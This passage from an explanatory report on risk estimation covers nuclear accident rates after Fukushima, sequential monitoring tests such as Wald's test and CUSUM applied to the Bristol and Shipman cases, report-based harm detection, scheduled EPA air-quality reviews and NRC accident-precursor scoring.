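The rule also shows that a clean record is weak evidence for claims of extreme safety. US reactors had operated for about 3,840 reactor-years by the end of 2013 without a large early release (a rapid escape of radioactive material before people nearby have had time to leave). By the rule of three, that record excludes only rates above about 1 in 1,300 per reactor-year. To support a rate of one in a million, the world's roughly 430 reactors would have to run for almost 7,000 years without such a release, so any claim of that kind has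 to rest on engineering analysis.

The 3/n figure is an upper limit, and it can mislead anyone who uses it as a best estimate. Suppose an established operation has a known complication rate of 1%, and a new one has had no complications in 100 patients. A surgeon who takes the upper limit of 3% as the new operation's rate will reject it, although the evidence slightly favours it. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that conservative estimates can backfire in this way. It recommends being candid rather than conservative, by using everything known about the hazard to form a prior. However, the people who choose the prior may have a stake in the answer.

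*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* also points out that adding upper limits together gives too high a limit for the total risk. If ten parts of a machine have each run 1,000 times without failing, each has an upper limit of 0.3%, and adding these gives 3% for the whole machine. But a total failure rate of 3% would almost certainly have produced some failures in those tests, and the correct limit for the total is about 0.3%.

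### When an accident discredits the model

The Gamma calculation revises a number inside a model. An accident can also show that the model itself is wrong, which may justify a much larger revision.

Suppose a plant's accepted safety analysis puts the probability of a certain accident at 1 in a million per year, while a rival analysis puts it at 1 in 1,000. An engineer has 99% confidence in the accepted analysis and 1% in the rival. Then the accident happens. The probability that the rival is correct and the accident occurs is 0.01 × 0.001, or 0.00001. For the accepted analysis, it is 0.99 × 0.000001, or 0.00000099. The engineer's confidence in the rival should now equal its share of the total, about 91%. The estimated chance of such an accident in a given year rises from about 1 in 91,000 to about 1 in 1,100.

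This result depends most on whether 1% was the right probability for the rival before the accident. If the right figure was 1 in 10,000, the rival's probability afterwards would be 9%. People can always invent a theory after an accident that makes the accident look likely, so they need to ask how plausible that theory would have seemed the day before. The 1% must also take account of earlier years without such an accident. If it doesn't, and similar plants have already run for a combined 3,000 years without one, the rival's final probability drops to about a third. The calculation also assumes that there is no third explanation and that nobody has changed the plant since.

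*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) explains why it is necessary to give a small amount of confidence to a rival analysis. An expert's calculated probability is correct only if the argument behind it is sound, and that argument may contain a flawed theory, a poor model or an arithmetical mistake. If an analysis puts a risk at one in a billion, but one such analysis in a thousand contains a serious error, the one-in-a-billion figure is weak evidence of the actual risk.

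Fukushima is an example of such an error. The plant had 13 backup diesel generators. *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju, 2014) supposes that each had a 1 in 10 chance of failing in a given year. If they failed independently, the chance of losing 12 in the same year would be roughly 1 in 100 billion. The tsunami disabled 12 at once. The mistake was to treat the generators as independent when a single wave could reach nearly all of them, so slightly raising the estimated failure rate of each one would not correct it.

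However, an improbable accident does not always discredit the analysis. A good analysis lists thousands of unlikely sequences of failures, and one of them may happen. In the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) report *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016) recommend comparing the causes in the analysis with those of the actual accident. If the analysis included the sequence that occurred and gave it a reasonable probability, the accident may have been bad luck.

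### Nuclear estimates after Fukushima

In June 2011 an engineer and an economist argued in a French newspaper that a nuclear accident in the European Union within thirty years was certain. They divided the four reactor explosions at Chernobyl and Fukushima by 14,000 reactor-years of world experience, then multiplied by 143 European reactors and 30 years to get 1.22. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque objected in *How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents?* (2012) that a probability cannot exceed 1. The 1.22 is an expected number of accidents. Even if the accident rate is right, the chance of at least one accident would be about 70%.

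Escobar Rangel and Lévêque then made their own estimates from a list of ten core meltdowns between 1959 and 2011, counting Fukushima's three as one. They compared four models with and without Fukushima. The rates below are meltdowns per 10,000 reactor-years.

| Model | Before Fukushima | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate, from the record alone | 6.2 | 6.7 | +8% |
| Constant rate, with a prior from a US safety study | 4.1 | 4.4 | +8% |
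| Rate that changes steadily over time | 0.10 | 0.32 | 3.3-fold |
| Recent accidents count for more | 0.44 | 19.5 | 44-fold |

The first two models resemble the well-informed engineer. They treat the world's nuclear history as a single record, so a tenth meltdown makes little difference to their estimates. According to the third, meltdowns had become much rarer by 2010, so its estimate for that year is lower and a new meltdown is more surprising.

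The fourth model is the one that Escobar Rangel and Lévêque prefer. Each year it multiplies the weight of all earlier evidence by 0.814, a factor that it estimates from the data. By 2011 the most recent previous meltdown, at Greifswald in East Germany in 1989, counted for only about 1% of a new one. Fukushima was therefore almost the only accident that the model still took into account. (The paper's abstract describes the rise as tenfold, but the rates in its results differ by a factor of 44.)

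They prefer the fourth model because a statistical test rejects giving old and new accidents equal weight. But several of the ten meltdowns happened in the 1960s, when there were few reactors, and steady improvement in safety would also make those early accidents less informative. Under the third model, which allows for such improvement, the estimate rises only 3.3-fold. The fourth model's estimate is also hard to believe as a forecast, because it implies about 0.85 meltdowns a year across 433 reactors, while the list contains only three between 1980 and 2010. After ten years without a meltdown, the same discounting of older accidents would cut the estimate by nearly nine-tenths, even if no reactor had changed.

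Escobar Rangel and Lévêque defend the large jump on other grounds. Evidence of tsunamis higher than 10 metres in the area had emerged in the 1980s, and both the plant's operator and Japan's nuclear regulator ignored it. Other countries may have weak regulators and reactors in hazardous places too. That possibility is a good reason to raise the estimate for such plants by more than 8%, but it doesn't support any particular number and applies much less to a plant with a strong regulator on a safe site.

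### Which accidents to count

Siu and colleagues collected several estimates, all published after Fukushima, of how often reactor cores suffer serious damage. Each was based on dividing the number of accidents by the number of reactor-years. The choice of which accidents to count affects these estimates more than Fukushima itself does in the simpler models.

| Accidents counted | Estimated rate |
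|---|---|
| Eleven, including early and experimental reactors, with Fukushima as three | 1 in 1,300 reactor-years |
| Fermi 1 (1966), Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, and Fukushima as three | 1 in 2,600 |
| Chernobyl, and Fukushima as three | 1 in 3,600 |
| Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, and Fukushima as one | about 1 in 5,000 |
| Fukushima as three, among reactors with similar containment designs only | 1 in 630 |

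The highest estimate is about eight times the lowest. A broad definition of an accident gives more data, but much of it concerns events unlike the disasters that people fear. *Calculating nuclear accident probabilities from empirical frequencies* (2014) estimated that, in a random five-year period, the world has a 14% chance of an accident at level 7, the worst on the international scale, and a 67% chance of one at level 4 or above. The definition can also determine which model fits. In the 2014 version of their paper, Escobar Rangel and Lévêque report that the assumption of independent accidents fails when they include less serious ones.

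Fukushima counts as three accidents when estimating the average number of meltdowns per reactor-year, but as one when estimating how often the world has a nuclear disaster. Raju counts three because each reactor's years are also counted separately in the total number of reactor-years. But the three meltdowns had one cause, so they provide less evidence than three accidents at separate plants would.

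Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2017), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, counted nuclear accidents of many kinds and measured each by its cost, so that they would not have to rely on a handful of meltdowns. According to their 2015 preprint, they compiled the data from published sources, including press reports. They included any unintentional event at a nuclear facility, or elsewhere in the fuel cycle, that killed someone or did at least $50,000 of damage. They added $6 million to an accident's cost for each death. Because small accidents often go unreported, they used only those costing more than $20 million to estimate rates.

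They found about 0.003 such accidents per reactor-year, or slightly more than one a year worldwide. They also found that an accident ten times as costly is only about three to four times as rare. Together, these estimates give a 50% chance of an accident at least as costly as Fukushima every 60 to 150 years, which is the frequency used in the break-even calculation for Germany's phase-out.

In the preprint, Wheatley and colleagues had put the same 50% chance at 50 years and warned of "tremendous estimation uncertainty". They do not calculate the estimate without Fukushima, but the preprint's data show why one disaster can matter so much. Fukushima was only one of 174 accidents, but it accounted for nearly 60% of the total damage, so adding it multiplied the total by about 2.5. An even larger accident could do the same again. The preprint's average loss is about $1.5 billion a year if nothing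 worse than Fukushima is possible and about $5.5 billion if an accident ten times as costly is possible, and the accident record is not enough to determine which is right.

### The case against counting past accidents

George Apostolakis, then an NRC commissioner, argued in *Beware of the Assumptions* (2014) that dividing accidents by reactor-years wrongly treats all reactors, past and present, as interchangeable. He compared this to estimating a president's risk of assassination from the historical rate. Four US presidents were assassinated between 1789 and 2000, a rate of 1.9% a year and 48 times a firefighter's risk of dying at work, but nobody thinks a modern president faces that risk, because protection has changed.

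In another of his examples, an astronaut is about to fly after five similar missions, one of which failed. The simple failure rate is one in five whether the failure came first or last, but the astronaut would surely want to know which, because engineers may have fixed the problem if it came first.

The engineers may also have failed to fix the problem. With an unchanged failure rate of one in five, four successes in a row would still happen 41% of the time, so the later missions provide little evidence of a repair. The astronaut would need to know what the engineers changed. Reforms after nuclear accidents had mixed results in Wheatley and colleagues' data. Costly accidents became less frequent after Chernobyl, and the typical accident cost less after Three Mile Island, but the most extreme losses did not become less likely.

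Apostolakis prefers probabilistic risk assessment, in which engineers list the sequences of failures that could damage a reactor and estimate the probability of each. These assessments gave an average of about one core-damage accident per 21,000 reactor-years for US plants. The US record, with one such accident in 3,839 reactor-years, suggests a rate five or six times higher. But a single accident is weak evidence, and Apostolakis's 90% range for the rate runs from about 1 in 71,000 to 1 in 1,300, so the record is compatible with the assessments.

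The worldwide record is harder to reconcile with the American estimates. At the US plants' average rate, 15,000 reactor-years should produce about 0.7 accidents. If only Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima count, there have been three, and the chance of at least that many is about 4%. Raju's list of meltdowns at commercial reactors has six, even counting Fukushima as one, and the chance of at least six is about 1 in 10,000. This comparison applies recent American estimates to older and foreign reactors, so it can't show that the estimates are wrong, but it suggests that they would be a poor guide to the world's reactors.

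Raju tested a much bolder claim from Indian officials, who had cited a rate of one core-damage accident per 10 million reactor-years for the Russian-designed reactors at Kudankulam. Raju used the six accidents on record to calculate a probability of about 4 in 10²⁴ that the true rate was that low. Allowing for safety improvements at any plausible pace changes the result little, but the calculation still relies on accidents at old reactors to assess a newer design. Such a small probability mainly shows that either the claimed rate is wrong or the accident record comes from a different kind of reactor.

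Siu and colleagues share most of Apostolakis's objections but concede that a large gap between the record and the assessments should prompt engineers to re-examine their methods. That seems the best use of the worldwide count, which can show that precise-looking assessments are incomplete even though it can't give the risk of a particular plant.

### From belief to policy

It is reasonable to revise a risk estimate substantially after one disaster if the system has little operating history, like a new reactor design or a newly released AI model. A large revision is also reasonable for a system with a long history if the accident reveals a mechanism that the safety analysis omitted, or a common cause that can defeat several safeguards at once. The revision should then extend to every system that shares the weakness. If accidents of a familiar kind occur about as often as expected, the estimate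 should hardly change, even if one of them kills many people.

Whether to change a policy is a separate question, because it also depends on what an accident would cost and what prevention would cost. In *The economic assessment of the risks of nuclear power accidents*, Bizet and Lévêque (2016) give the example of a new reactor in Britain. Their estimates of the chance of a large release of radiation range from 1 in 10 million per reactor-year, based on the manufacturer's safety target, to 1 in 10,000, based on past accidents. If the damage were €180 billion, even the higher estimate would add only €1.70 to the cost of a megawatt-hour, which they consider small beside the cost of building the reactor. Someone could therefore raise the estimated risk a thousandfold and still decide to build it. If the damage were €500 billion, the figure used earlier for a Fukushima-sized accident, the added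 cost would still be less than €5 per megawatt-hour.

If the potential harm is enormous or irreversible, a strong precaution may be justified even when an accident barely changes the estimated probability. The precaution was probably justified before the accident too, and the accident only drew attention to it. Sakurai (2023) quotes the Japanese government's inquiry into Fukushima, which called for preparing for a disaster on that scale "regardless of its probability of occurrence". This is sensible advice for emergency plans, since hospitals and evacuation routes are useful whatever the cause. It is less helpful for deciding which technologies to allow, because almost any technology has some tiny probability of causing a disaster.

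*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) discusses this objection in connection with AI. It argues that the worse the possible harm, the lower the probability needed to justify action. Critics reply that a sufficiently frightening story could then justify forbidding anything. The paper answers that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. It acknowledges that these come from expert judgement, but compares them with engineers' warnings before the space shuttle Challenger was lost in 1986, which were not based on large statistical trials either. The answer is fair, but experts disagree widely about AI, so whether action is justified may depend on whose estimate is used.

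A mistaken safety measure does less harm if it can be easily undone. In the first days after an accident, investigators rarely know whether it revealed a new failure mechanism or was bad luck, and a temporary shutdown gives them time to find out. Germany's three-month nuclear moratorium in March 2011 was easier to defend on these grounds than the permanent closures that followed. A permanent measure should be based on an estimate of the risk that will remain after engineers make the obvious repairs, which may be lower than the risk before the accident.

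## How can accumulating harm set off a revision by itself?

A disaster makes it obvious that the rules are due for review, but no single event does this for an ongoing harm, such as that from silica dust. Regulators can instead agree in advance to review the rules once a set amount of evidence has accumulated, or on a scheduled date regardless of the evidence.

### Why repeated checks produce false alarms

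A significance test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm if it is run once, on an amount of data chosen beforehand. The chance is higher for an operator who tests every week whether the rate of harm has changed and investigates whenever the result is significant. Chance makes any record drift above and below its true average, and someone who checks often is likely to catch it at an extreme. Five evenly spaced checks on a growing record have about a 14% chance of producing at least one false alarm, and a hundred have about a 37% chance. If the checks never stop, a false alarm is eventually certain.

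Medical researchers have the same problem when they look at a trial's results before it ends, and they can solve it by demanding stronger evidence at each look than they would for a single test. *Sequential methods and trial protocols* lists a 1984 rule for trials with five looks, which requires a p-value below 0.0038 at the first look and relaxes this to 0.0432 at the last. That works when the number of looks is fixed in advance. A regulator who monitors a product for as long as people use it needs a test that stays valid however often anyone checks the data.

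### Wald's test

The mathematician Abraham Wald devised such a test during the Second World War, for inspecting munitions. His sequential probability ratio test compares two rates, an acceptable one (r0) and an unacceptable one (r1). After n events in an exposure of T, the score is

n ln(r1/r0) − (r1 − r0)T

The score is the logarithm of the ratio between the record's probability at the unacceptable rate and its probability at the acceptable rate. Every event raises the score by a fixed amount, and every unit of exposure lowers it. The alarm sounds when the score reaches ln((1−β)/α), where α is the tolerated chance of a false alarm and β that of a miss. If the score falls to ln(β/(1−α)) first, the monitoring ends and the operator accepts the lower rate.

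Suppose one harmful event per million uses is acceptable but two are not, and the operator tolerates a 1% chance of either error. Each event then adds 0.69 to the score, each million uses subtracts 1, and the alarm level is 4.6. The table shows what happens if events arrive at exactly their average rate.

| Uses so far | Events at the acceptable rate | Score | Events at twice that rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
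| 3 million | 3 | −0.9 | 6 | 1.2 |
| 6 million | 6 | −1.8 | 12 | 2.3 |
| 9 million | 9 | −2.8 | 18 | 3.5 |
| 12 million | 12 | −3.7 | 24 | 4.6 (alarm) |
| 15 million | 15 | −4.6 (accept) | – | – |

The test detects a true doubling of the event rate after roughly 12 million uses and 23 or 24 events. A test with the same error rates but a fixed stopping point would need about 32 million uses. Wald's test would take about three months on average for the earlier system whose incidents rose from four a month to eight, and it would have lower error rates than the fixed four-month count.

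Wald's alarm level limits false alarms however often the record is checked. A score of 4.6 means that the record is 99 times as probable at the unacceptable rate as at the acceptable one. Every record that sets off the alarm has at least this ratio, so a system running at the acceptable rate is at most 1/99 as likely to set it off as one running at the unacceptable rate.

Larger increases set off the alarm much sooner. If the rate rises tenfold, the alarm comes after about eight events and fewer than a million uses. It always takes at least seven events, because six add only 4.2 to the score. A single accident therefore can't set off the alarm, however terrible it is. This prevents an overreaction to one vivid case, but it also means the score doesn't reflect what an accident reveals or how many people it hurts.

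The choice of r0 and r1 is a policy decision, and a poor choice can undo the benefit of the test. In the example, a system that causes 1.44 events per million uses has an even chance of setting off the alarm, and the test takes about 30 million uses on average to decide. An operator who considers that rate too high needs to choose a lower r1 and accept a longer wait.

Basing the acceptable rate on a short record is also risky. *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation* (Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues, 2012) describes how the British government set English hospitals targets for cutting bloodstream infections with MRSA, a bacterium that resists common antibiotics. It calculated each target from the hospital's cases in 2003–04. The Taunton and Somerset trust had 23 cases that year, down from 37 the year before. It then had 40, 41 and 38, and missed its target each time, largely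 because the 2003–04 count had been low by chance. An average over several years would have been a fairer starting point.

### Catching a later change

Wald's test suits a question with a final answer, such as whether to accept a batch of shells. But a product in daily use can be safe for years and then become dangerous after a change in its design or its users. If the operator keeps adding to the same score, the safe years lower it and delay the alarm. After 15 million uses at the acceptable rate, the score is about −4.6. If the rate then doubles, the score has to climb 9.2 points to reach the alarm, which takes about 24 million uses, twice as many as from a score of zero.

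The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which the British statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, removes the credit by resetting the score to zero whenever it would fall below zero. The additions and subtractions stay the same. With the alarm level at 4.6, a CUSUM detects a doubling after about 10 million uses on average, even if the doubling begins after years of good results.

Monitoring never ends with an all-clear, so a false alarm will eventually happen. Engineers therefore describe a CUSUM by the average time between false alarms, which in this example is about 400 million uses. Raising the alarm level by 0.69, the amount one event adds, roughly doubles that interval but delays detection of a real doubling of the event rate by only about 1.8 million uses. This is why a well-designed CUSUM can have few false alarms without being very slow.

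### Bristol and Shipman

Two British scandals led statisticians to try these methods on deaths. A public inquiry estimated that between 1991 and 1995 about 30 to 35 more children under one died after heart surgery at the Bristol Royal Infirmary than would have died in a typical unit. Harold Shipman, a general practitioner (GP) near Manchester, murdered patients from 1975 until 1998. In *Shipman's statistical legacy*, Spiegelhalter and Best (2004) give the inquiry's count as 215 confirmed and 45 probable victims. Few of the deaths in either case attracted attention individually, because babies with heart defects and frail old people often die.

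In *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests*, Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues (2003) retrospectively applied Wald's test to the records of operations on children under one at Bristol from 1984 to 1995 and of Shipman's patients aged 65 or over from 1979 to 1997. They also applied it to the record of a team of London surgeons who operated on adults.

Risk adjustment accounts for how ill the patients were in such a test. Before looking at the outcome, the analyst estimates each patient's chance of dying under normal care. One standard version is designed to detect a doubling of the odds of death. If a patient with a 5% risk dies, the score rises by 0.64, and if the patient survives, it falls by 0.05. For a patient with a 50% risk, a death adds only 0.29 and survival subtracts 0.41. A surgeon who takes on the hardest cases can therefore lose more patients than colleagues without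 setting off an alarm.

The researchers found that the test could have raised an alarm about Bristol once the 1991 edition of a national register of heart operations came out, with results from other centres for comparison. Operations at Bristol went on until 1995. The London surgeons' results did not deviate significantly from what the researchers expected.

For Shipman, the alarm would have come in 1985 or in 1997, depending on the source of the data and on whom the researchers compared him with. Most of the murders came after the earlier date. Spiegelhalter and Best note that a woman he killed in January 1986 was his 65th victim. By 1997 he was only a year from arrest. Ritchie, reviewing a later book by Spiegelhalter, reports a more hopeful estimate, that monitoring would have stopped Shipman by 1984 and saved 175 lives. All these dates assume that somebody was collecting the figures,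 but nobody had ever compiled death rates for individual GPs, and the national records needed to calculate them went back only to 1993.

Shipman's later record shows how a CUSUM can detect a pattern that is hard to see in one year's figures. In the early 1990s he had about ten more deaths a year than expected, according to Plus' *Could maths have caught Shipman*. After adjustment for ordinary variation among doctors, this was 1.7 standard deviations above average, which would hardly stand out among thousands of GPs. English hospital regulators later used a CUSUM that adds twice the amount by which a result exceeds one standard deviation. A steady 1.7 would add 1.4 a year, taking the score past 3, a common alert level, in the third year and past 5, a common alarm level, in the fourth. By 1998 his excess had risen to nearly 40 deaths, or 6.6 standard deviations, which would set off the alarm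 in a single year.

These analyses can't show how often the method would raise a false alarm, because the researchers chose Bristol and Shipman knowing that something terrible had happened in both cases. To estimate that rate, they needed to run the test on doctors whom nobody suspected.

### Thousands of doctors at once

For the Shipman inquiry, a team at Imperial College London used CUSUM charts to monitor the death rates of 1,009 GPs from 1993 to 1999. Twelve GPs, including Shipman, crossed the alarm level. Investigators found that many of the other 11 doctors' patients had died in care homes, which probably explained the high rates. The data included patients' ages but little about their health, and death rates varied more than 30-fold between doctors even after adjustment for age.

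England and Wales then had about 27,000 GPs. If the same share of them had set off an alarm, investigators would have had to look into about 320 doctors, almost all of them probably innocent. A false accusation of murder could ruin a doctor's career and frighten patients away from care. But investigators can easily check where a doctor's patients died without accusing anyone. Spiegelhalter and Best recommend treating the alarm as a screening tool that starts a cautious investigation in stages. If alarms are handled this way, 11 mistaken ones for each doctor like Shipman may be quite acceptable.

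A higher alarm level would remove the mistaken alarms that come from chance. To keep the total chance of a false alarm across 27,000 charts at 1%, an operator can divide the tolerated error for each chart by 27,000. In Wald's test this raises the alarm level from 4.6 to 14.8, so it takes about three times as long to catch a real doubling. A higher level wouldn't remove the mistaken alarms caused by care homes, because those doctors' patients really did die more often, and only better data on the patients would fix that.

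England's hospital regulator at the time, the Healthcare Commission, faced the problem on a larger scale. In 2007 it began to monitor deaths among about 1,200 categories of patient in some 160 hospital trusts, or up to 200,000 charts at once. With so many charts, trying to avoid every false alarm would have hidden many real problems. The statisticians instead aimed to keep the false discovery rate, the share of alarms that are wrong, below 10%. They therefore set the alarm at a level that a normally performing hospital would have about a one-in-a-thousand chance of exceeding.

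Between August 2007 and July 2008 there were 85 alerts. Staff first checked whether how the hospital recorded its data, or an unusual mix of patients, could explain each alert, and then pursued 42 with the hospitals. In 2009–10 about 30% of the alerts the regulator handled led to an improvement plan. This suggests that the charts were detecting real problems, although a plan doesn't prove that care had been bad or that it got better.

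An accurate alert does not always lead to a prompt investigation. Mid Staffordshire, a hospital trust in the English Midlands, had been triggering alerts for several kinds of death since mid-2007. The trust repeatedly blamed coding errors, and the regulator did not open an investigation until March 2008. The investigators found that death rates had long been too high, particularly among emergency patients. A trigger rule should therefore state how long an explanation can postpone an investigation and who has to verify the explanation.

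Regulators also need a way to find the problems their triggers miss. They discover false alarms by following them up, but a missed problem stays hidden until the harm becomes obvious. In a separate programme, the Healthcare Commission inspected some hospitals because their data looked worrying and others at random. Spiegelhalter and colleagues report that in 2006 inspectors rejected 26% of the high-risk hospitals' claims to have met a standard and 13% of those from randomly chosen hospitals. The data helped inspectors find unsound claims, but the random inspections showed that hospitals with unworrying data could not be assumed to meet the standards.

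### When nobody knows how many people were harmed

Wald's test needs a reasonably complete count of harmful events, but a regulator often has only the reports that people choose to send in. For this situation, Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, propose a test that compares each group's share of the reports with its share of the people who use the product. If young men receive 5% of a vaccine's doses but account for 30% of the reports of a side effect, they are overrepresented sixfold.

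Their preferred version works like a series of bets. Suppose a group makes up 10% of users, and the regulator wants an alarm if the group sends in more than 20% of the reports. A gambler's money grows by 80% when a report comes from the group and shrinks by 20% when it doesn't. If the group's true share of reports is exactly 20%, the gambler breaks even on average. In a fair game, the chance of ever reaching ten times the starting money is at most one in ten. A tenfold gain is therefore good evidence that the true share is higher, no matter how often anyone checks. The actual method changes the size of the bets as reports arrive, to reach a decision sooner.

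Dai and colleagues test many groups at once, so they require a larger gain. With 29 groups and a 10% chance of any false alarm, the money has to grow 290-fold. In the example above, if the group really sends in half of the reports, a tenfold gain takes about 13 reports and a 290-fold gain about 31. Testing 29 times as many groups therefore takes less than three times as many reports, and in the vaccine data the correction made only a modest difference.

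They tried the method on reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, submitted to a US government database after vaccination against COVID-19. The researchers divided the vaccinated population by age and sex and set the trigger at twice a group's expected share. They then ran the test on the reports in the order they arrived. It would have flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on 8 May. In June, advisers to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention described a likely link with the vaccines.

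The real lead would probably have been shorter, because the researchers selected the myocarditis reports in advance. They acknowledge that someone in early 2021 would have needed a reason to look at that condition, such as the case studies doctors were then publishing. Even without any vaccine, young men get myocarditis more often than most people, so their overrepresentation does not prove that the vaccine was responsible. But they still stood out when the researchers raised the trigger to three times the expected share. The test would have flagged them on 5 April, early enough to justify a proper comparison with unvaccinated men.

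The test's main weakness is that some groups report harm more readily than others. Dai and colleagues show that if a group's number of reports per actual harm is at most b times the average, and the group is overrepresented in the reports by a factor of at least β, its true risk is at least β/b times the average. For example, a group that reports at most 25% more readily than average and is overrepresented by a factor of 1.75 has at least 1.4 times the average risk. However, b can't be determined from the reports alone.

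A second experiment shows how much this can matter. The researchers took US mortgage applications from 2019, in which journalists had already found racial disparities, and simulated complaints from applicants whom three large lenders had rejected. They wanted to detect loan refusals to people whose debts were low relative to their income. They tested three assumptions about who complains, using 115 groups defined by race, sex and age. The table gives averages over 100 simulations.

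| Who complains | Reports before an alarm, trigger at 1.2 times expected share | True relative risk of flagged group | Reports before an alarm, trigger at 1.8 times | True relative risk of flagged group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly applicants with healthy finances | 638 | 1.70 | 16,425 | 1.98 |
| Everyone who is refused | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 | 1.89 |
| Mostly applicants with weak finances | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

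On average, the test found groups that lenders had turned down unusually often, even when most complaints came from people whom a lender had good reason to refuse. But the formula could not have guaranteed this, because in the last row the group that complained most readily sent in 2.7 times as many reports per actual harm as the average. At that rate, a group could be overrepresented by a factor of 1.8 even if its risk were only two-thirds of the average. Using a more cautious trigger also lengthened the wait, which became more than ten times as long when the trigger rose from 1.2 to 1.8.

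A comparison between groups also can't detect a harm that affects everyone equally, because no group's share of the reports changes. Detecting such a harm requires a count of exposure and a test like Wald's. But if the test relies on reports, a dramatic accident can distort it by making people more likely to report minor ones, so the number of reports may jump even though the product is no more dangerous. A trigger meant to be independent of publicity would then respond to it. Measures that don't depend on anyone's decision to report, such as hospital records or automatic logs, are safer.

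A report database is useful only if somebody has to act on it. In a later paper, *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) propose such a system for AI products, among others, and make this requirement part of its definition. The organisation that collects the reports has to say in advance which patterns would lead to which action.

### Reviews fixed by the calendar

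Some harms develop too slowly, or have too many causes, for anyone to count them as events. Deaths from fine particles, the tiny specks of soot and dust that coal plants and other sources release, are an example. For air pollution, the US Congress therefore chose to trigger reviews on a schedule. The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to complete a thorough review of the science and its air quality standards every five years, and to revise the standards where appropriate. The agency may also revise them sooner.

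The annual limit for fine particles, in micrograms per cubic metre of air, has developed as follows.

| Year of decision | Annual limit | Years since the previous decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 15 (first limit) | – |
| 2006 | 15 (kept) | 9 |
| 2012 | 12 | 6 |
| 2020 | 12 (kept) | 8 |
| 2024 | 9 | 3 |

The EPA has taken more than five years to complete each scheduled review of this limit, and it finished several only after a lawsuit. Still, it lowered the limit twice in 27 years without a disaster to prompt it, while OSHA, which had no comparable duty to review its silica limit on a schedule, took 45 years to change it once. Average levels of fine particles in the United States fell by roughly 40% between 2000 and 2022. The limits account for only part of this decline, because cheap natural gas displaced coal and other rules made engines and power plants cleaner.

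A scheduled review forces the agency to make a decision and explain it, but doesn't force it to tighten the limit. The EPA under the first Trump administration completed its review in 2020 and kept the limit at 12 (Vargas, 2026, *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA’s 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard*). After Joe Biden took office in 2021, the agency identified newer studies that supported a stricter limit, added them to its scientific assessment in 2022, and lowered the limit to 9 in 2024, well before the next review was due. Its scientific advisers had unanimously called 12 inadequate (Jones, 2026, *PM2.5 violations after D.C. Circuit ruling*). Most of them favoured a limit between 8 and 10, and a minority between 10 and 11. The new limit was projected to prevent 4,500 premature deaths a year by 2032 (The Standing, 2025, *EPA used litigation to circumvent Clean Air Act rulemaking*).

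Industry groups and several states challenged the early revision in court, in a dispute about how much evidence such a change requires. In November 2025 the EPA, by then under the second Trump administration, took their side. It told the court that it "now confesses error" (quoted in Mitchell Williams' *U.S. Court of Appeals Addresses EPA Motion for Vacatur*) because it had tightened the limit without a thorough review. On 26 June 2026 the federal appeals court in Washington unanimously upheld the limit. The judges held that only the five-yearly reviews have to be thorough, and that requiring a thorough review for every revision would keep the agency from responding promptly to new science. They also confirmed that the EPA may not weigh costs when it sets these standards.

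The objection to early revisions has some force, because an agency that chooses both when to revise a limit and which new studies to consider could pick the timing and evidence that suit it. A full review at a fixed time makes this harder. But full reviews take six to nine years, so the power to act early would be of little use if every early change required one. The court answered that an early revision must still be well reasoned and supported by evidence, which judges can check. This arrangement seems sensible, since scheduled reviews limit how long a bad standard can last and early revisions let the agency act on strong evidence in between.

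In August 2026, business groups asked the Supreme Court to review the ruling, arguing that the EPA had skipped the thorough scientific review (Chemnick, 2026, *Industry asks Supreme Court to scuttle Biden soot standards*). Twenty-five states also asked for a review, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Urges Supreme Court Review of EPA’s Air Rule* (2026).

A new limit also does little until somebody applies it. The EPA has to name the areas whose air breaks the limit, and then state and local governments have to plan how to clean it up. The deadline for naming them was 7 February 2026, and the EPA missed it, according to the consultancy ALL4. Environmental and health groups and a coalition of states and local governments sued over the delay. In July a federal court in California ordered the agency to finish by 6 February 2027, according to Earthjustice's *Court Orders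 EPA to Implement National Soot Standard*. Congress set the EPA's deadlines, but they were hard to ignore because outsiders had the right to sue.

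## How can a single event be weighed by what it reveals?

In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power and they found the open valve in about twenty minutes, so nothing melted. Eighteen months later the same kind of valve failure and the same mistake led to the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. A count of harmful events would have excluded the 1977 incident, because it harmed nobody. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, now scores such events by how close they came to an accident.

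### Scoring a near accident

The NRC set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in the summer of 1979, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004). A precursor is an event that could have been the first part of a serious accident. The programme scores each precursor by the probability that it would have led to core damage, meaning overheating bad enough to damage the reactor's fuel.

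Analysts calculate the score by taking the failures that happened as given and estimating how likely the remaining safeguards were to fail too, even if they worked. Suppose a storm cuts a plant off from the electricity grid and one of its two backup generators doesn't start. The other generator works, and the plant shuts down safely. If that generator had a 1 in 20 chance of failing, and the operators would then have had a 1 in 50 chance of not restoring power in time, the event scores 1 in 1,000.

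When a safeguard is broken for months but nothing occurs that requires it, analysts calculate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage over that period. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* gives the thresholds for this increase.

| Probability of core damage | Classification |
|---|---|
| At least 1 in 1,000,000 | Precursor |
| At least 1 in 10,000 | Important precursor |
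| At least 1 in 1,000 | Significant precursor, included in reports to Congress |

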